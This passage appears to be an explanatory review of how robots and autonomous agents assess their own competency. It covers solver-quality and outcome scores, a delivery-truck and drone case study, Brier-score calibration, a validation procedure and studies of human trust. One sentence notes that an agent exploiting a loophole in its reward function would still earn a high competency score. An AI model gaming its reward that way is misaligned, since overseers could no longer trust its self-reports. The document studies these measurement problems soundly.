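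M = sign(μ_C − μ_T) × √f × H, where f = |μ_C − μ_T| / (r_H − r_L)

Here r_H and r_L are the highest and lowest rewards in the surrogate's training data. The final score is

I_S = 2 / (1 + e^(−5M))

A score of 1 means the planners are about equally good. Scores near 0 mean the candidate is much worse, and scores near 2 mean it is much better.

These formulas correct two apparent misprints in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. The paper subtracts the candidate's mean from the trusted planner's, which would give better candidates lower scores; the 2018 paper has the right order. Both papers also divide M by 5 instead of multiplying it by 5. With division, a candidate whose mean fell short of the trusted planner's by the whole range of rewards would still score at least 0.90. But the papers report scores as low as 0.002 and describe the score as levelling off when M is near 1 or −1, which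 fits multiplication.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trusted planner's average reward is 600 and the candidate's is 0, both with a standard deviation of 300, and that rewards in the training data span 3000. Then H is 0.63, f is 0.2 and M is −0.28, so the score is 0.39. Dividing by 5 would have given 0.97, and the dispatcher would have thought the planners were nearly equal.

Israelsen and colleagues first tried the score on made-up reward distributions. One candidate had a lower average than the trusted planner and the other a higher average, and both had a larger spread. The scores depended heavily on the range of rewards:

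| Range of rewards across tasks | Candidate with lower average | Candidate with higher average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.667 | 1.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.215 | 1.291 |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 1.739 |
| 0.005 | 0.000 | 1.995 |

One extreme reward in the training data can hide a real difference between planners, because it widens the range and moves every score closer to 1.

The score also ignores differences in risk when the two averages are equal, because f is then 0 and the score is exactly 1. For example, the short road and the detour described earlier both earn +240 on average. A candidate that took the short road would therefore match a trusted planner that took the detour, even though the candidate would lose a fifth of its loads. If the candidate's average is slightly higher, extra risk can even improve its score. If it averages 10 more than the trusted planner, on a range of 1000, and both have a standard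 deviation of 100, the score is 1.01. Increasing the candidate's standard deviation to 300 raises the score to 1.12.

### Results on the delivery truck

The truck's planner used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions from the current state and concentrates on the promising ones. Israelsen and colleagues made better and worse planners by varying the search depth, which is the number of actions the planner looks ahead. They compared these planners with a trusted planner without using a surrogate.

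On a network of 13 junctions, the trusted planner had a depth of 9, meaning it looked 9 steps ahead. Planners with depths of 6 to 10 were about as good, while those with depths of 1 to 3 were much worse. On a network of 45 junctions, the trusted planner had a depth of 25, and only the planners with depths of 22 and 28 came close to it. Depths of 7 and 10, which had worked well on the small network, were very poor on the large one, so testing the truck only on the small network would have badly misled a designer.

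Looking further ahead didn't always help. On the large network, a planner that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that these planners looked far enough ahead to detect the risk of capture, so they delayed and incurred a penalty at every step.

They then tested the surrogate, which consisted of two small neural networks, one for the mean and one for the spread. To train it, they generated 500 random road networks with 8 to 35 junctions and kept 341. They dropped networks that had too many roads per junction or in which the truck started too close to the goal or the gang. The surrogate's inputs were the number of junctions and the probability that the truck moves in the direction it chooses.

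| Chance of moving as intended | Candidate looking 3 steps ahead | Candidate looking 1 step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Slightly better than trusted | Moderately worse |
| 75% | Slightly worse than trusted | Much worse |

The results for the one-step planner make sense, because planning ahead is less useful when most moves go astray. The results for the three-step planner are harder to interpret, because the paper's main text gives the trusted planner a depth of 8 but the appendix on training gives 3. If the appendix is right, the candidate had the same depth as the trusted planner, and the small differences may come mostly from errors in the surrogate. The step penalty is also −200 in the training settings but −100 in the test settings, which would make any candidate look better than it was.

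The surrogate's inputs are a bigger limitation. The surrogate makes the same prediction for every network with 20 junctions and the same chance of moving as intended, even if the gang starts two junctions away in one network and across town in another. On a harder-than-average delivery, the candidate's simulated rewards fall but the prediction for the trusted planner doesn't. The solver quality score then drops because the task is hard, although it is supposed to assess the planner separately from the task. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that distances and road connections are probably relevant and say they wanted to demonstrate the method, not to build the best surrogate.

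### A drone that plans with a learned model

The aircraft study by Conlon and colleagues is another hybrid, with a learned model in the planner instead of the assessment. As in the earlier drone example, a simulated fixed-wing drone tries to visit as many of six targets as it can in a minute. Passing within 25 m of a target counts as a visit.

The learned part is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Conlon and colleagues collected 40,000 simulated one-minute flights in which the drone took random actions. They trained the network to predict the drone's next state from its current state and action. The state has 18 variables, including position, speed, wind and battery charge. They had the network predict ten seconds ahead during training and penalised its errors at every step.

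Each second, the planner generates many possible sequences of control-surface movements and thrust settings, and uses the network to predict where each would lead. A reward function written by the researchers ranks the sequences. The drone carries out the first action of the best one, and then the planner starts again.

For the assessment, Conlon and colleagues ran 25 rollouts of the whole mission in calm air and 25 in a constant wind of about 7 m/s. They scored three outcomes with generalized outcome assessment, using standards that a supervisor could set. The results were:

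| Outcome | Calm air, mean and standard deviation | Wind, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% ± 23 | 27% ± 23 |
| Time to first target | 17 s ± 4 | 16 s ± 8 |
| Targets visited | 3 ± 0 | 2.5 ± 1 |

With 25 rollouts in each condition, the difference in battery charge is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper then uses these results to answer a supervisor's questions. Asked whether it will finish with at least 40 percent battery, the drone reports "very good" confidence in calm air and "very bad" in wind. For reaching a target within 20 seconds, it reports "very good" in both conditions. For visiting three targets, it reports "very good" in calm air and an even chance in wind, and for four targets it reports "very bad" in both. A single overall score would not have shown that wind rules out some missions but not others.

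The paper is unclear about which model produced the rollouts. Its method sections describe running them in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, but a figure caption calls them samples from the learned world model. This matters because the planner also uses the learned model, so only rollouts in Gazebo could reveal bad decisions caused by that model's errors.

The study also didn't compare the forecasts with real flights. It shows that the scores respond plausibly to wind, but not that a real drone would have about 27 percent of its battery left. Simulations in Gazebo can't confirm that figure, because the researchers also made the simple battery model used there.

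Simulating 25 flights takes 46.7 seconds on average, which is too slow to reassess during the 60-second mission. If the wind changed halfway through, simulating the remaining 30 seconds would take about 23 seconds, assuming computing time is proportional to flight length. The supervisor would get the new forecast with less than 7 seconds left. Conlon and colleagues note that a ground robot can stop while it reassesses, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air.

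### How errors pass between parts

An error in one part of a hybrid often shows up in another part's score. For example, the truck's outcome score of −1 with an unconverged policy, mentioned earlier, came from the easiest of the three road networks, where a fully converged policy got a high score.

Solver quality can help to tell an unfinished policy from a hard road network:

| | Good solver quality | Poor solver quality |
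|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome score** | The truck meets the standard | The truck meets the standard, but a better planner might do more |
| **Poor outcome score** | The task is too hard for this truck | The planner may be the problem, so improve it and reassess |

Israelsen and colleagues say that the outcome score can be trusted only when solver quality is good, while solver quality doesn't depend on the outcome score in the same way. The first claim is too strong. Rollouts measure what the truck's actual policy would do, so a score of −1 is a correct forecast for a policy that has not converged, as the paper says. Poor solver quality makes the cause of an unfavorable forecast unclear, but it doesn't make a favorable forecast wrong, provided the truck has the same policy and computing time on the road as in the rollouts.

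The drone may have a similar problem. Conlon and colleagues attribute its greater battery use in wind to the extra thrust and steering it needs. But the network might also predict less accurately in wind, which would lead the planner to choose manoeuvres that waste energy. The paper doesn't measure solver quality, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. A designer could test them by giving the drone a slower planner that uses Gazebo itself to predict the result of each action. If the drone then finished with much more battery in the same wind, the network's errors would account for at least part of the extra use.

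An error in the world model can be harder to notice because it affects several indicators at once. Suppose the simulated gang is slower than the real one. Both the candidate and the trusted planner then escape easily in simulation, so solver quality is close to 1 and the outcome score is high. The two indicators appear to confirm each other, but both rely on the same inaccurate world model.

Errors in the surrogate can also hide a bad planner. In the earlier example, a candidate that averaged 0 scored 0.39 against a trusted planner that averaged 600. If the surrogate had wrongly predicted an average of 0 for the trusted planner, the candidate would have scored 1, and the dispatcher would have blamed a poor outcome score on the roads rather than on the planner.

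Perception errors can pass into a knowledge-based check in the same way. In a test by Guarino and colleagues, the robot's map included all 12 objects in a simulated scene, plus one duplicate. If the map had left out a drink can, the robot could have reported the task as blocked even though its arm, gripper and software were all working. A person would notice that the can was there only if the report named it as the missing object.

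### Three ways to combine the indicators

A system can report its competency indicators under different rules, each of which can hide a different fault. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that it could report all of them or only the worst one. They also note that a combined score could account for how some indicators depend on others. One way to do this is gating, in which the system shows one indicator only if another is good enough.

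**Reporting all the scores** keeps the most information, but the dispatcher has to interpret them. The different scales make this harder, because an outcome score of 1 is the best possible, while a solver quality of 1 only means that the planner matches the trusted one. Subtracting 1 from solver quality would put both on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 in the middle. Even then, four good scores can look like four separate pieces of evidence when they all come from the same wrong model.

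**Taking the lowest score** prevents a good score from covering up a bad one, but it can hide the cause of the problem. Suppose a policy that has not converged gets an outcome score of −1 and a solver quality of 0.2, which is −0.8 after rescaling. The system reports −1 for outcomes, and the dispatcher again blames the roads. The rule can also reject a truck unnecessarily. If the outcome score is 0.6 and the rescaled solver quality is −0.6, the truck may well meet the standard, but the system reports −0.6. A truck on its first delivery has no record, so a low score for past experience could stop it from ever building one. Each added indicator also raises the chance of a false warning. If each of five independent indicators is wrongly low 5 percent of the time, at least one will be wrongly low about 23 percent of the time.

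**One score can gate another.** The system might show the outcome score only if model validity is above a threshold, and otherwise report "unknown". This stops a dispatcher from relying on a forecast from a model that has already failed. However, it can hide a fault in the gate itself. If the model's predictions are so vague that no observation counts as surprising, the gate will always open. A strict threshold withholds forecasts that would have been good enough. The event-triggered method is related, but a surprising observation triggers a new forecast instead of hiding the old one.

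For the truck, it is probably best to combine reporting and gating. Model validity should gate both the outcome score and solver quality, since both come from simulations in the same model. The outcome score should then inform the decision to send the truck, and solver quality should be reported with it to help explain a poor result. Solver quality should not gate the outcome score, because that would reject an imperfect planner that is good enough for an easy delivery. The truck's record of real deliveries should bypass the gate, because a run of lost loads is still evidence when the model is wrong.

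## Checking whether a self-assessment is accurate and useful

A record of real deliveries can show whether the truck's self-assessments were right, which is not the same as showing that the truck is good at its job. A designer has three separate questions to answer:

- Can the system do the task to the required standard?
- Does its estimate match how often it actually succeeds?
- Do people make better decisions when they see the estimate?

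A truck that fails on every run and forecasts failure every time is useless for deliveries, but its self-assessment is perfect. If a truck always arrives but forecasts only a 50% chance of arriving, it delivers reliably but assesses itself poorly. Even an accurate forecast doesn't help if the dispatcher misreads it or approves every run anyway.

### Why a system can be confidently wrong

Israelsen and colleagues compare an overconfident machine to a person with the Dunning–Kruger effect, who does a job badly and lacks the knowledge to notice. A common cause of overconfidence in a machine is that it uses the same faulty model to make a plan and to estimate the plan's success.

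When a planner picks the route with the highest estimated success rate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the model underestimates as often as it overestimates. Suppose ten routes all have a true success rate of 80 percent, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 88 percent on average. A second model with unrelated errors would estimate the chosen route's success rate at about 80 percent on average.

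Israelsen and colleagues say their framework has two protections. A poor score for model validity casts doubt on the scores that depend on the model, and the agent can't lower the competency standard because it comes from outside. They concede that both protections are limited, because most of the data behind the scores still come from the agent's own version of the task. If the standard is a minimum reward, an agent that exploits a loophole in its reward function will also get a high competency score.

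One of their own checks has this limitation. They plotted the outcome and solver quality scores for 341 generated road networks, with the result of one simulated delivery on each. Successes were more common where both scores were high. They had settled the formulas before making the plot, so they couldn't have tuned the scores to fit it. But they simulated the deliveries in the same model that produced the scores, so the plot shows that the scores summarise the model well, but not whether the model matches any real road.

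The plot also includes lucky successes, such as a run where the truck earned a reward of 793 on a network where both scores were low. A single good or bad delivery is weak evidence of whether a forecast was accurate, so checking forecasts requires many runs.

### DARPA's four criteria

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme asked its contractors for metrics covering four aspects of a self-assessment. Israelsen and colleagues list them, and the tests in the last column are examples for the truck:

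| Criterion | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment capture everything that influences competency? | Change the weather, load and lighting, and look for changes that affect deliveries but not the forecast |
| Correctness | Does it have the right effect for each influence? | Compare the predicted drop in success on wet nights with the actual drop |
| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of competency accurately? | Compare forecast probabilities with results |
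| Reliability | Does the system keep performing at the stated level? | Repeat the comparison over weeks or months |

A truck's self-assessment can do well on one criterion and badly on another. If the truck forecasts a 60 percent success rate for both June and July, then succeeds on 90 percent of runs in June and 30 percent in July, its forecast matches the average of the two months but is 30 points too low for June and 30 points too high for July.

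The programme applied these metrics to agents that did not use their competency reports to improve their performance, which makes the results easier to interpret. If a robot forecasts failure, asks for help and then succeeds, its forecast looks wrong even though it may have been right about what would have happened without help.

### The Brier score

Israelsen and colleagues recommend assessing fidelity with the Brier score, which measures how far forecast probabilities are from results. The score is the average of (f − y)² over all runs, where f is the forecast probability that a run succeeds and y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1.

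Suppose a truck succeeds in 6 of 10 runs. If it forecasts a 90 percent chance of success every time, its Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33. If it forecasts 60 percent every time, its score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. A truck that fails all ten runs and forecasts 0 percent every time scores 0, the best possible score.

When the true chance of success is p, the average score for a forecast f is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term comes from chance. The second penalizes any forecast other than p, so a system can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call such a score proper. Hathidara's training reward for a language-model agent was one minus this squared-error score.

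A single forecast for all runs is rarely the best a system can do. Suppose the truck succeeds on 54 of 60 dry nights and 6 of 40 wet ones, which is again 60 percent overall:

| Forecast for dry nights | Forecast for wet nights | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.23 |
| 90% | 15% | 0.11 |

The forecasts in the second and fourth rows are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match the actual success rates, but only those in the fourth row would help a dispatcher choose a night. The forecasts in the third row rank the nights as well as those in the fourth, so they have the same AUROC, but a dispatcher who relied on the 70 percent forecast would lose most of the wet-night loads. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, so a designer who wants to know which is poor has to measure them separately.

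To check calibration, the designer can group runs with similar forecasts and compare each group's forecast with its success rate. If 50 runs had forecasts of about 90 percent and 40 succeeded, the success rate was about 10 percentage points below the forecast. If the forecasts were right, 10 or more failures would occur about 2 or 3 percent of the time. The expected calibration error is the average size of this gap across all groups, weighted by the number of runs in each.

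Brier scores are comparable only on the same set of runs. A truck that succeeds 99 percent of the time scores 0.01 by always forecasting certain success. That is better than every score in the table, but the forecast gives no warning of failures. A fairer test compares the system's score with the score it would get by forecasting its average success rate every time.

### Converting a confidence score into a probability

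Outcome assessment scores can't go straight into the Brier formula, because they weigh successes and failures by their margins and so aren't probabilities. The drone in the earlier example had to visit three targets and did so in 60 percent of rollouts. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.33 when successful rollouts reached exactly three targets and failed ones reached none, and 0.86 when successful rollouts reached six and failed ones reached two. If a designer treated these scores as probabilities, the expected Brier score would be about 0.31 in both cases, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 60 percent, so the drone would seem poorly calibrated even if its simulator were exactly right.

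If the rollouts are available, the designer can use the share that meets the standard as the forecast. Otherwise, the designer can use past runs to learn how often runs with each score succeeded. Platt calibration fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and results, while isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. To turn a verbal label such as "very good" into a probability, the designer also has to count how often runs with that label succeeded. In each case, the designer has to test the conversion on runs that weren't used to fit it.

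Neither curve can reorder scores, so they don't help if the original score ranks runs badly. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich instead train a second model to assess the first model's assessments, using four features. On a simulated navigation task and a real robot-arm task, the second model calibrated the forecasts as well as the two curves did. It also separated successes from failures very well, even when the first model was much worse at this.

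### A validation procedure

A designer can combine these checks into one procedure:

1. Before testing, write down the competency standard, the time at which the system must give its forecast, and the forecast error that would be unacceptable.
2. Hold out whole conditions, such as a road network or a month of weather, that played no part in building the system or converting its scores.
3. Add deliberate disturbances. Some should be in the system's model or rules and some should be missing from them. Include harmless changes too, to find out whether the system loses confidence for no reason.
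4. Record the forecast, then run the task whatever the forecast was, either in a separate simulator or with a person ready to intervene. If the system skips the runs it would refuse, nobody can tell which refusals were right.
5. Report the results for each condition as well as overall, along with the number of runs, since a handful can't support a strict standard.
6. Count false confidence and needless refusal separately. False confidence means approving a run that fails, and needless refusal means declining a run that would have succeeded.
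7. Repeat the tests after any change to the system, and from time to time even without one.

The rough-ground experiment in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* is a good example of the third step because it separated an error in the world model from a difficult task.

An overall figure can hide the balance between false confidence and needless refusal, just as it can hide the difference between wet and dry nights. Here are two invented systems, tested on 100 runs of which 80 would succeed:

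| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and succeeded | 66 | 76 |
| Approved but failed (false confidence) | 4 | 14 |
| Refused and would have failed | 16 | 6 |
| Refused but would have succeeded (needless refusal) | 14 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 82% |

If a lost load counts ten times as much as a needless cancellation, System A's mistakes add up to 54 units and System B's to 144. System B could still be the better choice for the robot that fetches slippers.

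This procedure can still miss problems that nobody thought to test for. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. Someone who didn't design the system should therefore choose at least some of the disturbances.

### Do reports improve people's decisions?

The delivery experiment mentioned at the start provides some of the best evidence that they do. Its 255 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, all saw maps of the truck, the gang and the destination. Some also saw the outcome score in words, some saw the solver quality score, some saw both and some saw neither. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot for approving a run that ended in capture and lost a little for cancelling.

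Israelsen and colleagues report that participants who saw both scores did significantly better than the other groups and completed more deliveries on average. These participants also said they trusted the truck slightly more. The truck used the same planner in every group, so the difference can't be explained by a better truck.

However, the deliveries seem to have come from the same model as the reports. If so, the experiment tested only whether people can use self-assessments when the model is right. It had no group that saw false reports.

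Another online experiment did include false reports. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) summarises its results as better performance, better-informed choices of autonomy and increased trust. A second 2022 paper, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, describes the trust results more cautiously. The project page *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making* lists both papers under a single study of 155 people, so they shouldn't count as two independent results.

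Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid and could switch at any time between driving by hand and letting the robot drive. Only the area near the robot was visible. A crater ended the task, and debris could push a self-driving robot off course. Conlon and colleagues randomly assigned participants along two lines:

- **Reports.** The robot gave either "informed" reports, based on 100 simulations of each task, or labels picked at random from "very bad" to "very good".
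- **Driving.** The robot either followed its policy or replaced about half of its choices with random actions.

Every participant also did a set of tasks without reports. They started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. So aborting was better than letting the robot drive the whole way only if the robot had more than a 60 percent chance of failing.

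Participants failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. Conlon and colleagues report a moderate effect, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But their test statistic and the 904 tasks it covers imply a value of about 0.15, which is usually considered small. The test also seems to treat every task as independent, although each person did several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The quality of the robot's driving had a larger effect, with a Cramér's V of 0.35.

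Fewer failures don't necessarily mean more successes, because participants also aborted more tasks when they saw reports. The analysis doesn't separate sensible aborts from needless ones.

The most worrying result came from the random reports, which participants tended to follow whether or not they were accurate. They took over more of the driving after "bad" or "very bad" and left more to the robot after the other labels. An inaccurate self-assessment could therefore be worse than none, but the experiment didn't settle this because Conlon and colleagues left the random reports out of their statistical comparison of failures.

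The informed reports weren't always accurate either. According to the paper, the simulations assumed that the robot would follow its policy, but some robots acted at random about half the time. The reports therefore overstated how well these robots would drive. Separate results for each combination of report and driving would show whether people noticed this and stopped relying on the reports.

### Evidence from real robots and newer studies

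Israelsen and colleagues overstate the evidence when they cite *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* as a human-participant study that found similar benefits on real hardware. The paper's only human testing was the ten demonstrations described earlier, with its first author as the supervisor. There was no comparison without reports, and the paper itself calls for full human-subject studies. The demonstrations show that an expert who knows how the system works can use its reports, but not how well anyone else would do.

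In a follow-up project, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, 21 participants worked with a real ground robot that updated its forecasts during the task. The project examined whether the forecasts help people divide their attention between the robot and other work. The project page gives no results.

University of Colorado Boulder's *Designing autonomous robots for use on Mars and closer to home* (2024) describes a field trial at a research station in the Utah desert, where a crew of six lived for two weeks as if on Mars. Before a task, their four-wheeled robot reported whether it could reach an area, avoid obstacles and get back on its battery. After some early technical problems, it completed every site survey the crew requested. Because every survey succeeded, the trial can't show whether the reports would have warned the crew of a failure. The university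 describes no comparison with a robot that gave no reports. The mission commander, Pawel Sawicki, also co-authored the journal article on the trial, *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025).

Other recent studies haven't yet run the test with people that would answer the question. In their 2025 paper on the simulated drone, Conlon and colleagues argue that its reports would help operators calibrate their trust, but they didn't try the reports on operators or check the forecasts against real flights. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) report baseline results from a simulated task, collected before they add the AI system they plan to study.

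### Why more trust isn't a success in itself

A good report should lower people's trust in a robot that performs poorly, so a rise in trust doesn't show that a report is good. If a robot succeeds half of the time but people conclude from its reports that it succeeds 80 percent of the time, they will trust it more and probably make worse decisions.

The 155-person study shows why designers should measure trust separately from performance. Participants trusted the better driver much more. Informed reports raised their ratings of the robot's capability and reliability only slightly, and neither increase was statistically significant. Yet there were fewer failures when participants received these reports. Conlon and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the questionnaire was about the robot's performance, and participants may not have counted the quality of its reports as part of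 that. The reports may also have helped people decide when to rely on the robot without changing their overall opinion of it.

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) illustrates the danger of judging by trust or use alone. With an unreliable robot, the simulated operators kept their trust high despite repeated failures, and the gap between trust and actual performance reached 33.2, compared with 8.9 in a scenario with a heavy workload but a stable robot. The operators also kept using the unreliable robot, so measuring use alone would not have revealed the problem. Because the operators were simulated, the result shows how such a failure could develop, but not how often it happens with real people.

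A better test is whether people rely on the robot when it would succeed and take over when it would fail. As in the validation procedure, a study can count both kinds of mistake, which here are relying on a robot that would fail and taking over from one that would succeed. A future study could compare people who see accurate reports, random reports, no reports or only the robot's average success rate. If the average worked as well as the accurate reports, there would be little reason to compute a new assessment for each task.

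### Measuring the robot, the person and the team

If a report doesn't improve decisions, the designer needs to know where it went wrong. Norton and colleagues organise their metrics around four stages. The robot assesses itself, it communicates the result, the person interprets it, and the robot then interprets the person's response. Some of the metrics for each stage are:

| Stage | Examples of metrics |
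|---|---|
| Robot's self-assessment | Match between uncertainty and performance, predicted versus actual completion time, number of interventions |
| Robot's communication | Clutter, comprehensiveness, transmission time |
| Person's understanding | Clarity and completeness of comprehension, time needed to understand, expectations |
| Robot's perception of the person | Accuracy of its predictions about the person, coordination time, workload, stress, trust |

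In Norton and colleagues' running example, a robot collects bolts and screws in a bin and delivers them to a person building gearboxes. Suppose the robot estimates a 30 percent chance that the next bin will be late. If bins with this forecast are late 60 percent of the time, the self-assessment is inaccurate. If the forecast is accurate but reaches the builder after the bin was due, the communication is too slow. If the builder takes "30 percent" to mean that 30 percent of the bolts will be missing, the problem is comprehension. And if the builder understands the warning and starts fetching parts by hand, but the robot keeps heading for the same shelf, the robot has failed to detect the change of plan.

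Each of these faults needs a different remedy, and fixing one may not be enough to help the team. The team in the example aims to produce a certain number of gearboxes per hour, so the designer should also measure hourly output with and without the reports. A report could be accurate and easy to understand but still slow the team down, because the builder has to stop work to read it.
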